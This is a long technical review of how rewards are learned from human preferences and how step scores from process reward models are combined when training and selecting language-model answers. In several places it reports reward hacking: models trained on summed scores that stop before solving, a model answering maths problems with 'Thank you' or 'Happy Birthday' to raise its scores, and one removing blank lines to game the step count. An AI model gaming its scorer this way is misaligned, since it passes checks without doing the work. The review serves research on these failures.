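This is still the standard method. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same formula, and *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) gives the same loss with discounted sums.

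### Four answers that no sum can fit

Suppose the sandwich owner compares each good run past the two shelves with each bad one. As before, b₁ and c₁ are the rewards for bread and cheese at the first shelf, and b₂ and c₂ are those at the second.

| Better run | Worse run | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| bread, cheese | bread, bread | γ(c₂ − b₂) |
| cheese, bread | cheese, cheese | γ(b₂ − c₂) |
| bread, cheese | cheese, cheese | b₁ − c₁ |
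| cheese, bread | bread, bread | c₁ − b₁ |

The first two margins are negatives of each other, and so are the last two, so at most one margin in each pair can be positive. Therefore, no per-step reward can get more than two of the four comparisons right.

Minimising the loss doesn't even achieve that. If the model predicts the owner's first answer with probability p, it predicts the second with probability 1 − p, and together they add −log[p(1 − p)] to the loss. This is lowest at p = ½. The same is true of the other pair, so the lowest possible loss is 4 log 2 ≈ 2.77, with every prediction at 50%. Bread and cheese then earn the same reward at each shelf, and all four runs tie. Repeating the same four questions would give the same result.

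The earlier reward that ranked bread then cheese best of the four runs is more useful but has a higher loss, about 3.25, because two of its margins are 1 and two are −1.

If the designer asks for some comparisons more often than others, the fitted reward will contradict some of the owner's answers. Suppose the first comparison appears three times as often as the second. The loss for these two is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of ¾ and the second ¼. The reward then ranks two pieces of cheese above cheese and bread, although the owner said the opposite every time.

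Christiano and colleagues allow for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. That doesn't help here, because the predictions for opposite margins still add up to 1, so 50% is still the best fit.

Removing the reward model may not help either. Khorasani and colleagues train a policy directly on preferences. In their version for whole trajectories, a trajectory's score depends on the probability that the policy would take all its actions. This probability is a product with one factor per step, so its logarithm is a sum. If the policy sees only the shelf, the four margins cancel as before, and the best-fitting policy chooses at random at both shelves, so the robot makes a sandwich half the time.

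A designer can detect some of these failures from the loss. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, prove that if the total loss is below log 2, the reward ranks every training pair correctly, because a single misranked pair adds at least log 2. But a larger loss doesn't prove that any pair is misranked, since a thousand correct predictions at 99% add up to a loss of about 10. It is simpler to count the training pairs that the fitted reward misranks.

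### Judging where a clip leads

The sandwich comparisons are between finished runs. Comparing short clips creates a separate problem, because people may also judge what is about to happen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits, so it loses no reward. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape, which lowers its reward. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would probably choose the second.

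There are three main models of what people are comparing:

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip, as in the standard method.
- Regret is the amount of return the agent lost by not acting optimally, so lower is better. If actions have certain outcomes, it equals V(start) − [partial return + V(end)], where V is the best return available from a state.
- Bootstrapped return is the partial return + V(end), where V is the future return that the person expects, rightly or wrongly. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed this general version.

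To compare them, take a simplified version of an example by Marklund and Van Roy. A robot is in a corridor of seven cells, with treasure in cell 7 at the right-hand end. Each step costs 1 and reaching the treasure earns 10. Both clips start in cell 2. In one the robot takes a single step left, and in the other it takes two steps right. The answer depends on whether the person knows that the left-hand end is a dead end or believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right:

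| Model and belief | One step left | Two steps right | Chance of choosing two steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, either belief | −1 | −2 | 27% |
| Regret, dead end | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Bootstrapped return, dead end | 3 | 5 | 88% |
| Regret, corridor wraps round | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Bootstrapped return, corridor wraps round | 8 | 5 | 5% |

With the correct belief, for instance, the best return from cell 4 is 10 − 3 = 7, so moving two steps right has a bootstrapped return of −2 + 7 = 5. Partial return gives the wrong prediction for someone who knows about the dead end, because it counts only the penalty for the extra step.

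Regret and bootstrapped return agree here because both clips start in cell 2. They disagree when one robot steps from cell 6 back to cell 5 and another steps from cell 2 forward to cell 3. Someone who knows the corridor would give the first clip a bootstrapped return of 7 and the second 5, since the first robot is still closer to the treasure. But the first robot has a regret of 2 and the second has none, because regret measures the quality of the decision, while bootstrapped return measures the situation the robot ends up in.

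### Evidence from people

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The clips showed a delivery van on a 100-cell grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and other events carried smaller penalties or bonuses. The researchers taught participants these values as sums of money, so the researchers knew which reward the participants were meant to have in mind.

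The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret predicted people's choices better, though neither model predicted them very closely. Some of the loss was unavoidable because participants could answer "same", and that answer gives a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. When the partial returns of two clips differed by a fixed amount, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which is more direct evidence for regret.

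With about 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards learned with the regret model produced near-optimal agents more often than rewards learned with the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. These results include a second batch of comparisons that Knox and colleagues collected solely to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, the partial-return model's agents did worse than a van that moved at random.

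Marklund and Van Roy also cite the experiments by Christiano and colleagues as a sign that people anticipate later rewards, because the learned reward was high for behaviour that usually came before a success. This is weak evidence about people, because Christiano and colleagues offered that explanation for a result with 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, which used only the true reward within each clip. A network can learn such a pattern simply because the behaviour and the later reward often appear in the same clip.

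### When the choice of model makes no difference

If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the formulas show when the models must agree:

- Partial return and bootstrapped return give the same margin if both clips end in the same state, because V(end) cancels.
- Regret and bootstrapped return give the same margin if both clips start in the same state and the person's expectations match the best achievable returns.
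- All three agree on finished runs from the same starting state, since nothing more can happen after they end.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares whole trajectories instead of clips partly to avoid errors from a wrong model of the judge. The sandwich runs also meet the third condition, so switching from partial return to regret or bootstrapped return doesn't change the four margins. The margins conflict under all three models because per-step rewards are added up.

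Longer clips take more time to judge, but very short ones can be hard to follow. Christiano and colleagues found that a longer clip helped more than a shorter one, though less per frame. When trained on human answers, their agent never got past the first level of the video game Q*bert, and they suspect the short clips confused people.

### What happens when the model of the judge is wrong

The standard method often works even though partial return describes people's preferences poorly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by regret and the designer fits partial returns, the network learns each action's optimal advantage, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one in that state. The best action gets 0 and every worse action gets a negative number.

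In the corridor, a step to the right gets 0 and a step to the left from cell 2 gets −2. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can get a total of at most 0, which it does by always taking the best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. The learned numbers also give earlier feedback, because a mistake is penalized as soon as the agent makes it.

The argument relies on the best action scoring exactly 0 in every state. If small errors give a loop a positive total, an undiscounted agent can gain by repeating it forever, as with the badly designed bonuses in the previous section. Knox and colleagues found that the harm from such errors depends on the highest total available from a loop. They recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, which avoids summing the advantages.

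The argument also requires people to be right about the environment. Someone who thinks the corridor wraps round would consider stepping left from cell 1 a perfect move, so that step would get 0 and stepping right would get −2. An agent trained on these numbers would push against the left-hand wall forever, because each push gets 0.

With bootstrapped return, the learner fits two functions, a reward for each step and a value for each final state. The false belief about the corridor can then go into the value of cell 1, which the designer discards after training. Suppose a person compares clips by imagining one consistent way for the future to unfold. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward and a value function together fit all of that person's choices, the reward ranks lotteries over endless runs correctly. The imagined future can be wrong, but its long-run behaviour must not depend on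 where it starts. The theorem also assumes that a suitable per-step reward exists, so it does not apply to the sandwich owner.

Marklund and Van Roy also work out which combinations of judge and learner recover a correct reward from unlimited comparisons:

| How the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | not always | yes |
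| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest choice in the table, but it needs a lot of data. In a test on a 25-cell grid, two simulated people shared a goal but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped round. The method recovered nearly the same reward from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster from clips that ended in the same state. The third row of the table is also a reason for caution, because the delivery-van experiment favoured regret over partial return, and people are often wrong about how an environment works.

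### Rewards that use the history

A network that also takes earlier steps as input can learn the history-dependent reward that corrected the sandwich ranking. All four margins are then positive, so scaling up the rewards brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, make two changes to the standard formula. The reward r̂ₜ for step t depends on every step of the clip up to that point, and each step also has a weight wₜ that depends on the whole clip. The score of a clip is

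w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + wₙr̂ₙ

and the weights add up to 1. A large weight on the worst or last moment could reproduce the peak-end judgements that people often make. In a maze, the weights rose sharply when a simulated four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

The researchers compared clips themselves and fitted three kinds of reward to the same answers. One used only the current step, one used a recurrent network with a running memory, and one was the Preference Transformer. They then trained agents on each reward and measured their performance with the benchmarks' own scores:

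| Tasks | Per-step reward | Recurrent memory | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Moving objects | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Memory alone can't explain these results, since the recurrent network did worse than the per-step reward at moving objects. The Preference Transformer also did well when a program answered the comparisons by adding up per-step rewards, so history was irrelevant. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history made the Preference Transformer's rewards easier to learn from. A double backflip was a better test of memory, because the reward has to count rotations. After 300 comparisons, a one-legged robot learned it with the Preference Transformer but not with a per-step reward.

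The weights can cause a misranking of their own, because Kim and colleagues use them to predict choices but leave them out when they train the agent. Suppose two clips have these rewards, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for their three steps:

| Clip | Rewards | Weighted score | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ending | 2, 2, 3 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Poor ending | 4, 4, 1 | 1.6 | 9 |

The model correctly predicts that people choose the clip with the good ending, but the agent receives more reward for the other one. A designer should therefore recheck the ranking of the training clips using the rewards the agent will actually receive.

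The recurrent network came from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. Multiple-instance learning is a way to learn about individual items when only their group has a label. Here the items are steps, and the label is a total score for the trajectory, not a comparison. In one task, treasure earns nothing unless the agent has already picked up a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. The mean squared error in the predicted total was 7.76 for a per-step model and 0.39 for the memory model that predicted rewards best.

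On nearly every measure, the memory model also outperformed the per-step model trained on perfect labels until the researchers swapped at least 30% of the memory model's labels. But they designed the tasks so that a per-step reward would fail, and they generated the labels with a formula. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn the memory a per-step reward lacks, but not that people's judgements usually require such memory.

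### Finding the cause of an error

A fitted reward can misrank some of its training pairs for reasons other than the per-step sum. Its prediction for a pair also moves towards 50% when two people disagree about that pair or one person answers carelessly. To check for this, the designer can ask the same person the same questions again. Suppose the answers stay the same and the comparisons are between finished runs from the same start. If Abel and colleagues' linear program finds no per-step reward that fits those answers, the misranking comes from summing per-step rewards.

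When the comparisons are between clips, the model of how people judge them could also be wrong. To test this, the designer can collect pairs of clips that share a start state and an end state. The person's expectations about the future cancel in these pairs, so if a per-step reward fits these pairs but not the others, people are probably judging where the clips lead.

A reward learned from too little data often fits its training pairs but fails on new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, before the agent could play well. In the video game Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they rallied endlessly. Comparing clips throughout training helps prevent this.

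More comparisons of the same kind don't always help. Adding a constant to every step's reward can reorder runs of different lengths, but Knox and colleagues point out that it never changes the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length. Rewards of −1 per step and +1 per step therefore fit comparisons of equal-length clips equally well, although an agent trained on +1 per step would avoid its goal for as long as possible.

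## Does adding up step scores misrank the work of language models?

Adding up step scores can misrank answers, usually because the answers differ in length. If most steps earn a positive score, an extra step usually raises the total, so a long wrong answer can outscore a short correct one.

A process reward model gives a numerical score to each step of a language model's reasoning or an agent's work. For a maths answer, a program often splits the text into steps at the blank lines. The reward model then scores each step based on the question and the answer up to the end of that step. Developers train it on people's labels of each step as right or wrong, or on estimates of how often an answer continued from that step turns out to be correct.

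The scores have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to the same question and a program keeps the one with the highest overall score. In reinforcement learning, the scores act as rewards. Both uses require choosing a rule for combining the scores.

The two-step impossibility doesn't apply to a scorer that takes in the whole text so far, so some set of step scores would give the right totals. If the actual scores don't, that is a specification failure. Most scorers estimate whether a step is correct rather than how much it adds to the value of the whole answer.

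### One bad step among many good ones

Suppose step scores run from −1 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right). The answers in this table come in pairs, with the wrong answer first in each:

| Answer | Result | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 0.9, one fatal step at −0.8 | wrong | 7.3 | 0.73 | −0.8 |
| Three steps at 0.9 | right | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 99 steps at 0.9, one fatal step at −0.8 | wrong | 88.3 | 0.883 | −0.8 |
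| Three steps at 0.85 | right | 2.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two steps at 0.3, one at −0.2 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.13 | −0.2 |
| Four steps at 0.9, one error at −0.8 that a later step corrects | right | 2.8 | 0.56 | −0.8 |

The sum misranks the first pair. To fix the ranking by changing only the fatal step's score, the designer would have to set it below −5.4, which is off the scale. The mean and the minimum both rank this pair correctly.

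The mean fails on the second pair because one fatal step in a hundred lowers it by only 0.017. It therefore ranks a long, wrong answer above a short one whose steps look slightly less certain. The minimum ranks this pair correctly but fails on the third, where it treats the corrected error like an uncorrected one. The sum and the mean rank the third pair correctly.

Agents often make errors and then correct them. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write code to analyse data. An agent may guess a column's name, get an error message, look at the file and carry on with the right name. General-purpose process reward models often gave these steps low scores even when the final answer was correct. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a scorer that gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to an error that the agent can still put right, and 0 to a fatal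 one. Ranking runs by their lowest step score would then at least separate a run that recovered from one that didn't. In best-of-16 selection on a set of data-analysis tasks, adding the middle score raised accuracy only slightly, from 39.8% to 40.9%.

### Products and length

If the scores are probabilities, developers often multiply them. When each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that every step is correct.

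Ranking answers by the product of their step scores is the same as ranking them by the sum of log p, where p is each step's score, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. A step that is certainly right gets a reward of 0 and any other step gets a negative one, so each uncertain step lowers the total. Twenty steps at 0.95 have a product of about 0.36, while five steps at 0.85 have a product of about 0.44, so the shorter answer ranks higher. That order is correct if the scores are accurate probabilities, but a scorer that gives 0.95 to even the most trivial step would push careful, detailed answers down the ranking.

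The geometric mean, the nth root of the product, removes this effect of length. In the example, it is 0.95 for the longer answer and 0.85 for the shorter one. But as with the ordinary mean, one very low score in a long answer lowers it only slightly: 99 steps at 0.95 and one at 0.01 have a geometric mean of about 0.91, still higher than that of five steps at 0.85.

No single rule for combining step scores suits every kind of work. One uncorrected error ruins a proof, so a product or a minimum makes sense there. When an agent answers forty separate customer emails, each good reply is useful and one bad reply doesn't undo the rest. A sum is reasonable for that job, provided that a bad reply lowers the total by about as much as it should.

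### Choosing among finished answers

How researchers currently combine step scores depends on the type of score. Following earlier work, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies scores from models that classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the lowest score when scores can be any real number.

In best-of-N tests, the choice among the common rules often makes little difference. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the product with the last step's score for three small language models, each choosing from eight answers. Average accuracy was 40.6% with the product and 40.7% with the last score for one model, 23.7% and 24.7% for another, and 42.1% with both for the third. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, and the maximum did badly, as expected, because it ignores every error. The researchers still used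 the minimum by default, arguing that a single error invalidates a proof. Neither comparison included a plain sum. For questions about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) reports that the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules.

Accuracy after selection can hide a lot of reordering, because swapping one correct answer for another leaves it unchanged. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) examines the ranking directly by applying different rules to the same step scores. Deleting a step that scored 0.8 raises an answer's product by 25% but barely changes its geometric mean. Consistent with this, when steps were missing from an answer, the choice from the pool changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean, for all 14 combinations of scorer and test set. This is the nearest thing to a direct count of ranking changes, but it doesn't count misrankings, since a changed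 choice may be just as good. Also, neither rule sums the raw scores.

The rule also can't make up for a poor scorer. In data-analysis tests by Qiu and colleagues, accuracy with a large process reward model built for maths fell from 31.3% to 29.1% when the pool grew from eight answers to sixteen, while accuracy from taking the most common answer rose from 37.1% to 38.0%.

### What happened when a model trained on sums

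Training tests a scoring rule more severely than selection does, because the language model changes its answers to raise its scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared training on the sum of the step scores with training on the minimum. They built a scorer from PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps that people had marked for correctness. They trained three language models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with each model generating eight answers to a problem at a time.

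In the usual method, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones. If the credit is higher than a baseline, which depends on the other answers to the same problem, training makes the step more likely. Cheng and colleagues print the figures for one flawed answer, in which the model spends three steps thinking about the problem and six trying to solve it. The credits below leave out the baseline and discounting:

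| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
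| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the step scores are summed, training encourages the three thinking steps and discourages the attempt at a solution. The thinking steps alone add up to 2.71, so the model would have scored higher by stopping there. Models trained this way learned to do something similar. In one example, a model answers a trigonometry problem with a list of seven steps, ending with an instruction to combine the results, without working out any values.

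### Training on the worst step instead

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the score of the worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst score, and the steps after it get 0. Suppose the fatal step in the ten-step answer from the earlier table comes fourth. With this rule, the first four steps each get −0.8. With the sum, the first step gets 7.3 and the fatal step gets −0.8 + 6 × 0.9 = 4.6, because six good steps follow it.

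*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) shows that dynamic programming also works with several alternatives to the sum. It works with the minimum, for example, because the minimum reward of a run is the smaller of its first reward and the minimum of the rest. It also works with the mean, but the method must then track two numbers, such as the length and the total.

Cheng and colleagues avoided changing the learning method at all. They multiplied each score by a weight and went on adding:

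new score for step i = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / [e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)]

The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. As T approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight and the total becomes the minimum. As T grows, the weights become equal and the total becomes the mean. The main experiments use T = 0.1, which gives the ten-step answer a total of almost exactly −0.8. At T = 1, its total is about 0.26.

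For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these were the average scores on five sets of maths problems:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores, after 80 training steps | about 30% |
| Verified final answers only | 48.3% |
| Softened minimum of step scores | 49.3% |
| Softened minimum, plus verified answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Training with summed rewards collapsed at about step 25, whether or not it also used some verified answers. Training with the softened minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps, and on one test set it matched the accuracy of training on verified answers in about 30% as many steps.

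The gaps between the three successful methods are less certain than the collapse. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for the softened minimum, but the five results they list average 48.3%, which would make it level with verified answers. Nearly all of the further gain to 53.3% came from one small set of contest problems, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%.

### Thank you and happy birthday

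Using the minimum didn't stop the model from exploiting the scorer. After about 270 training steps, the model in the run that relied on step scores alone began answering maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Its step scores rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. The scorer rates each step without access to later ones, so it gave a harmless remark a high score even when the answer ended there. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only step scores, but adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it.

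The length effect had reversed. Adding a step can never raise a minimum, so the safest answer has as few steps as possible. But a sum would not have ranked the remark properly either. The sum, mean, minimum and product of a single step's score all equal that score, so none of them can correct it if it is wrong.

Another run went wrong because of its baseline. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other answers from each step's score. If that average is 0.1, an answer with three steps loses 0.3 and one with ten loses 1, even if their scores were otherwise equal. The model learned to leave out blank lines so that the program counted its whole solution as one step. A baseline that didn't depend on the number of steps fixed this.

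### How much the collapse proves

The collapse is good evidence against training on raw sums from a scorer like this one. It doesn't show how often sums misrank answers, because Cheng and colleagues didn't count the wrongly ordered pairs in a fixed set of answers.

The nine-step example suggests that the main problem was how credit is assigned within an answer, rather than ranking. The thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75 and the full answer has a minimum of −0.70, so both rules rank the unfinished answer first. But the sum rewards the thinking and punishes the attempt, while the softened minimum makes every step less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong one.

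Sums also grow with length, which can make the updates larger and less stable. The experiment can't separate this from the other effects, but a comparison of different values of T gives some evidence that it matters. With Qwen2.5-7B and the mixed signal, average accuracy after training was 42.8% at T = 0.01, 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at T = 1, compared with 38.6% for the original model. At T = 1 the total is already approaching a mean, yet the model improved. Perhaps any rule that stops the total from growing with length would have prevented the collapse. Training on the plain mean would be a simple test.

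### A case for sums

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses sums of later step scores with good results. It starts from a standard training method that samples several answers to a problem, checks the final results with a program, and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the group. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. For a small model, this happened on 45.6% of the MATH training problems.

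VeriGate uses step scores only for these problems. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, as in the method that collapsed for Cheng and colleagues. The program then subtracts the average credit across all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| Training signal | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
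|---|---|---|
| Verified answers only | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| Sum of later scores only | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Verified answers, with the product when all fail | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Verified answers, with each step's own score when all fail | 38.4% | 25.3% |
| Verified answers, with the sum of later scores when all fail | 41.6% | 27.8% |

Sums did better than products here, with or without verified answers. They also did better than giving each step only its own score. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the extra evidence in later steps. A step that looks good but leads nowhere gets little credit from later steps, while an odd-looking step that opens the way to a solution gets more. The comparison with products doesn't isolate the effect of adding rather than multiplying, because the product gives one number to the whole answer while the sums give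 each step its own credit. With a larger model, the product hurt results much less, averaging 40.9% against 42.0% for verified answers and 43.6% for VeriGate.

Sums are fairly safe in VeriGate mainly because they are never used to compare a right answer with a wrong one. When a group contains both, VeriGate uses the verified results instead. It uses the summed scores only to rank wrong answers against each other, where a mistake does less harm.

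Summed step scores can still favour longer answers. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every credit, or multiplying every credit by a positive number, doesn't change the standardised credits. But the proof doesn't cover adding a constant to every step's *score*, which raises each step's credit by an amount that depends on how many steps remain. Suppose two wrong answers have three and ten steps, and every step scores 0.9. The average credit is about 4.2. The short answer's first step has a credit of only 2.7, so all three of its steps fall below the average, while the first six steps of the long answer are above it. Training would therefore encourage most of the long answer and discourage all of the short one, even though every step had the same score.

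The scorer can also introduce a length bias. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on products of step scores, the wrong answers with high scores tended to have more words and more steps than the wrong answers with low scores. Extra steps should lower a product, so the scorer must have given these answers unusually high marks, perhaps for their neat layout. The trained model's answers averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from a second process reward model. For VeriGate, the two averages were 0.20 and 0.14.

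### Averages and floors for agents

The runs of agents that browse the web or operate a computer can have dozens of steps, and recent systems limit the effect of length in other ways. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents that use ordinary software by looking at the screen. Their judge gives the whole run a score and puts every step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score. The reward for a run is

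whole-run score + 2 × mean step score

Taking the mean of the step scores keeps a run from earning more reward just by going on longer. A mean handles a single fatal step poorly, but this matters less here because the whole-run score can fall sharply when the task fails.

Wan and colleagues tested adding the mean step score to the whole-run score on tasks in a presentation program. Success on new tasks rose from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs typically varied by about two points, so the gain is probably real, but it comes from one model and one program. They also tried adding each step's score to that step's reward. This changed the success rate by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across six combinations of model and software, with no consistent benefit. Step scores thus seem to have helped more reliably as a summary of the run than as a guide to which step deserved the credit. Qiu and colleagues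 also average their step scores in training, and give the average and the final result equal weight. This beat training on final results alone on two sets of data-analysis tasks.

Adding up penalties causes some scoring errors. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained research agents that can take up to 75 turns with tools such as web search. A language model scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The agent can gain 0.1 for succeeding unprompted, and it loses 0.1 for each of several bad habits, such as repeating a search. A run that breaks the rules by calling several tools in one turn gets 0. Tai and colleagues raise any negative total to 0, because otherwise an honest failure with two bad habits would score −0.2 and rank below the run that broke the rules.

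This floor turns the misranking into a tie, which still isn't quite right if the honest failure is better. With the floor, a run that has no chance of success also loses no reward for bad behavior. Tai and colleagues kept the floor throughout, so its separate effect is unknown.

The agent loses 0.1 for repeated searches whether it repeats one or fifty, so this penalty can't add up over a long run. The agent also earns nothing for each turn it takes. At every plotted stage of training, runs with wrong answers used more tool calls on average than runs with right ones, so a small reward for each call would have added more to the
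wrong runs' scores on average.

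## Do models that score the whole trajectory rank better?

A trajectory-level reward model scores the whole trajectory at once instead of adding up step scores. In direct comparisons, it often ranks finished answers at least as well as step-based scoring does. But current models still make many errors, especially on long trajectories and on those with one bad step among good ones.

These models take three main forms:

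- A scalar model gives each trajectory a number.
- A pairwise model reads two trajectories and picks the better one.
- A written-judgement model writes an assessment before it gives a score or a choice.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) writes the scalar form as r = R(p, τ), where p is the problem and τ is the full response. R doesn't have to be a sum over steps. In the two-shelf example, it can be 1 for any run that brings home bread and cheese and 0 for any other run. In principle, a scalar model can represent any ranking that a utility function can represent.

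Even with this freedom, a model can rank runs wrongly. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores a coding agent's finished run by a weighted sum of how well it meets each criterion on a list. It can therefore rank two failed runs by which got closer to the faulty code. But suppose finishing the task has a weight of 0.7 and avoiding damage has a weight of 0.3. A run that finishes the task but deletes the user's files then scores 0.7, while a harmless failure scores 0.3. As with the cup robot's penalty, the designer has to choose better weights.

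### A test with pairs of agent runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories released in April 2026. The two agents in each pair had the same request and software tools. About 70% of the trajectories were ordinary attempts by various language models. The rest contained deliberate faults, such as ignoring a budget or repeating a failed call, or small edits that made a good run slightly worse.

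Three language-model judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. They paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones, controlled for length, and kept a pair only if another judge confirmed the order. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs independently, and their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This kappa measures the two people's agreement with each other, not with the language models' labels.

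The table gives the accuracy of the best model of each kind, along with GPT-5. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Scalar model (Inf-ORM, 70B) | Trained written judge (RRM-32B) | General language model (Qwen-Plus) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy planning, one request | 79.9% | 75.2% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Hard planning, several requests | 65.0% | 62.1% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| Recovering from errors | 69.8% | 67.2% | 73.8% | 69.4% |
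| Refusing unsafe requests | 58.5% | 60.3% | 55.9% | 84.8% |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 66.9% | 61.2% | 63.7% | 69.7% |
| Average of all seven task groups | 69.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 68.5% |

No judge did well at everything. Qwen-Plus's lead over the scalar model is too small to show that one form is better, and Qwen-Plus had generated some of the trajectories. The hard planning group has only 73 pairs and the safety group only 51, so the scores for those groups are rough.

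Which type of model handles long runs worse depends on whether length is measured in tokens or turns. Pairwise judges did worse than guessing when the input exceeded about 32,000 tokens, while scalar models declined more gradually. A likely reason is that a pairwise judge has to read both runs at once. When Wang and colleagues counted turns instead, the scalar models did worse, with 52.0% accuracy on runs of more than 30 turns, compared with 65.8% for the language-model judges.

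Some of the errors resemble those from summing per-step rewards. Judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly. They also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a long run if the earlier turns had been helpful. A whole-trajectory model can learn to let many good steps outweigh one terrible step, even though it doesn't have to.

To see whether accuracy on these pairs matters in practice, the researchers had judges choose among four attempts by one agent on a separate test of tool use:

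| Method of choosing | Accuracy on the pairs | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.7% | 49.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 66.5% | 52.1 |
| RRM-32B | 66.5% | 52.4 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 54.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 55.1 |
| Always a successful attempt, if there is one | – | 61.5 |

Judges that did better on the pairs also chose better attempts, though five judges are too few to measure the relationship precisely. Qwen-Plus achieved nearly half of the possible gain over random choice.

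### Mistakes inside successful runs

A verdict on a whole run may be based on the full record or only on the final result. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied what the final result leaves out. They collected 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated a computer terminal or analysed biological data. People marked the first mistake in each run, if they could find one. Among the runs that solved their task, 44% of the software runs and 23% of the terminal runs contained a mistake.

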